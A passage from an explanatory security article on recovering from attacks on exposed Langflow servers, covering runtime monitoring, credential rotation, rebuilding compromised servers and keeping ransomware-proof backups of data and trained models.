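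Sysdig calls this kind of monitoring the "primary line of defense" when attackers move within hours, and sells a product that does it. Many of the same rules exist in Falco, an open-source tool that Sysdig created. Monitoring helps against flaws nobody knows about yet, but it works only once the intruder is running code, when a key may already have been stolen. A firewall would have kept the March attackers out, and Sysdig also recommends one, but lower on its list.

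### Replacing keys and rebuilding the server

Upgrading Langflow fixes the vulnerability but does not invalidate stolen keys. In its catalog entry for CVE-2026-33017, CISA tells agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the product. An agency that did only that could have left an attacker with valid keys to its databases. Sysdig and The Hacker News both advise replacing every credential the Langflow process could reach. Sysdig recommends this for any server that was publicly exposed, even without signs of a break-in.

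The firm should first disconnect the server and keep a copy of its disk as evidence. It should then cancel the old keys at the services that issued them, because deleting a key from Langflow does not cancel it. For the invoice workflow, those services are the mailbox, the AI company, the database and the mail service. The firm should put the new keys only on a clean server. If it puts them on the old one before upgrading, the next intruder can take them through the same flaw.

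CrowdSec also recommends upgrading Langflow before replacing its secret key. CVE-2026-33497 let strangers read that key from the server's disk, and anyone who has it can forge logins that still work after the upgrade.

Rebuilding the server from a fresh copy of the software is safer than repairing it, since the June intruder left a scheduled task that an upgrade would not have removed. Before restoring its workflows, the firm should check them for changes and delete any user accounts and Langflow API keys it doesn't recognise. It should also check the logs of the connected services from the earliest date an attacker could have got in, which is 18 March for a server that ran an exposed version in March 2026.

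### Backups that an intruder cannot reach

A backup protects against ransomware only if the intruder can't delete it. In June the agent found backup storage areas behind a default password. ENCFORGE also contains code to delete the restore copies that Windows keeps on the same disk. Clark therefore recommends offline backups or immutable ones, which even an administrator can't change or delete for a fixed period.

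Companies often leave trained models out of their backups because the files are large and staff assume they can be regenerated. The Hacker News suggests treating models like source code and production databases. A firm that has adapted a public model needs copies of its adaptation, training data and search indexes, and a record of exactly which public model to download again.

A team that trains a model continuously but backs it up once a month can lose up to a month of training in an attack, so teams should back up a model after each training run they would be unwilling to repeat. They should also keep a copy of the training data off the machine that holds the model, since one run of the ransomware could encrypt both.

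The firm then has to practise restoring its backups. Programs that depend on settings stored in a system like Nacos may not start until those settings are back, so staff need to know the right order and how long restoring takes. ENCFORGE's ransom note threatens to destroy the decryption key after seven days, and a firm that first tests its backup during that week may discover too late that the backup is incomplete.
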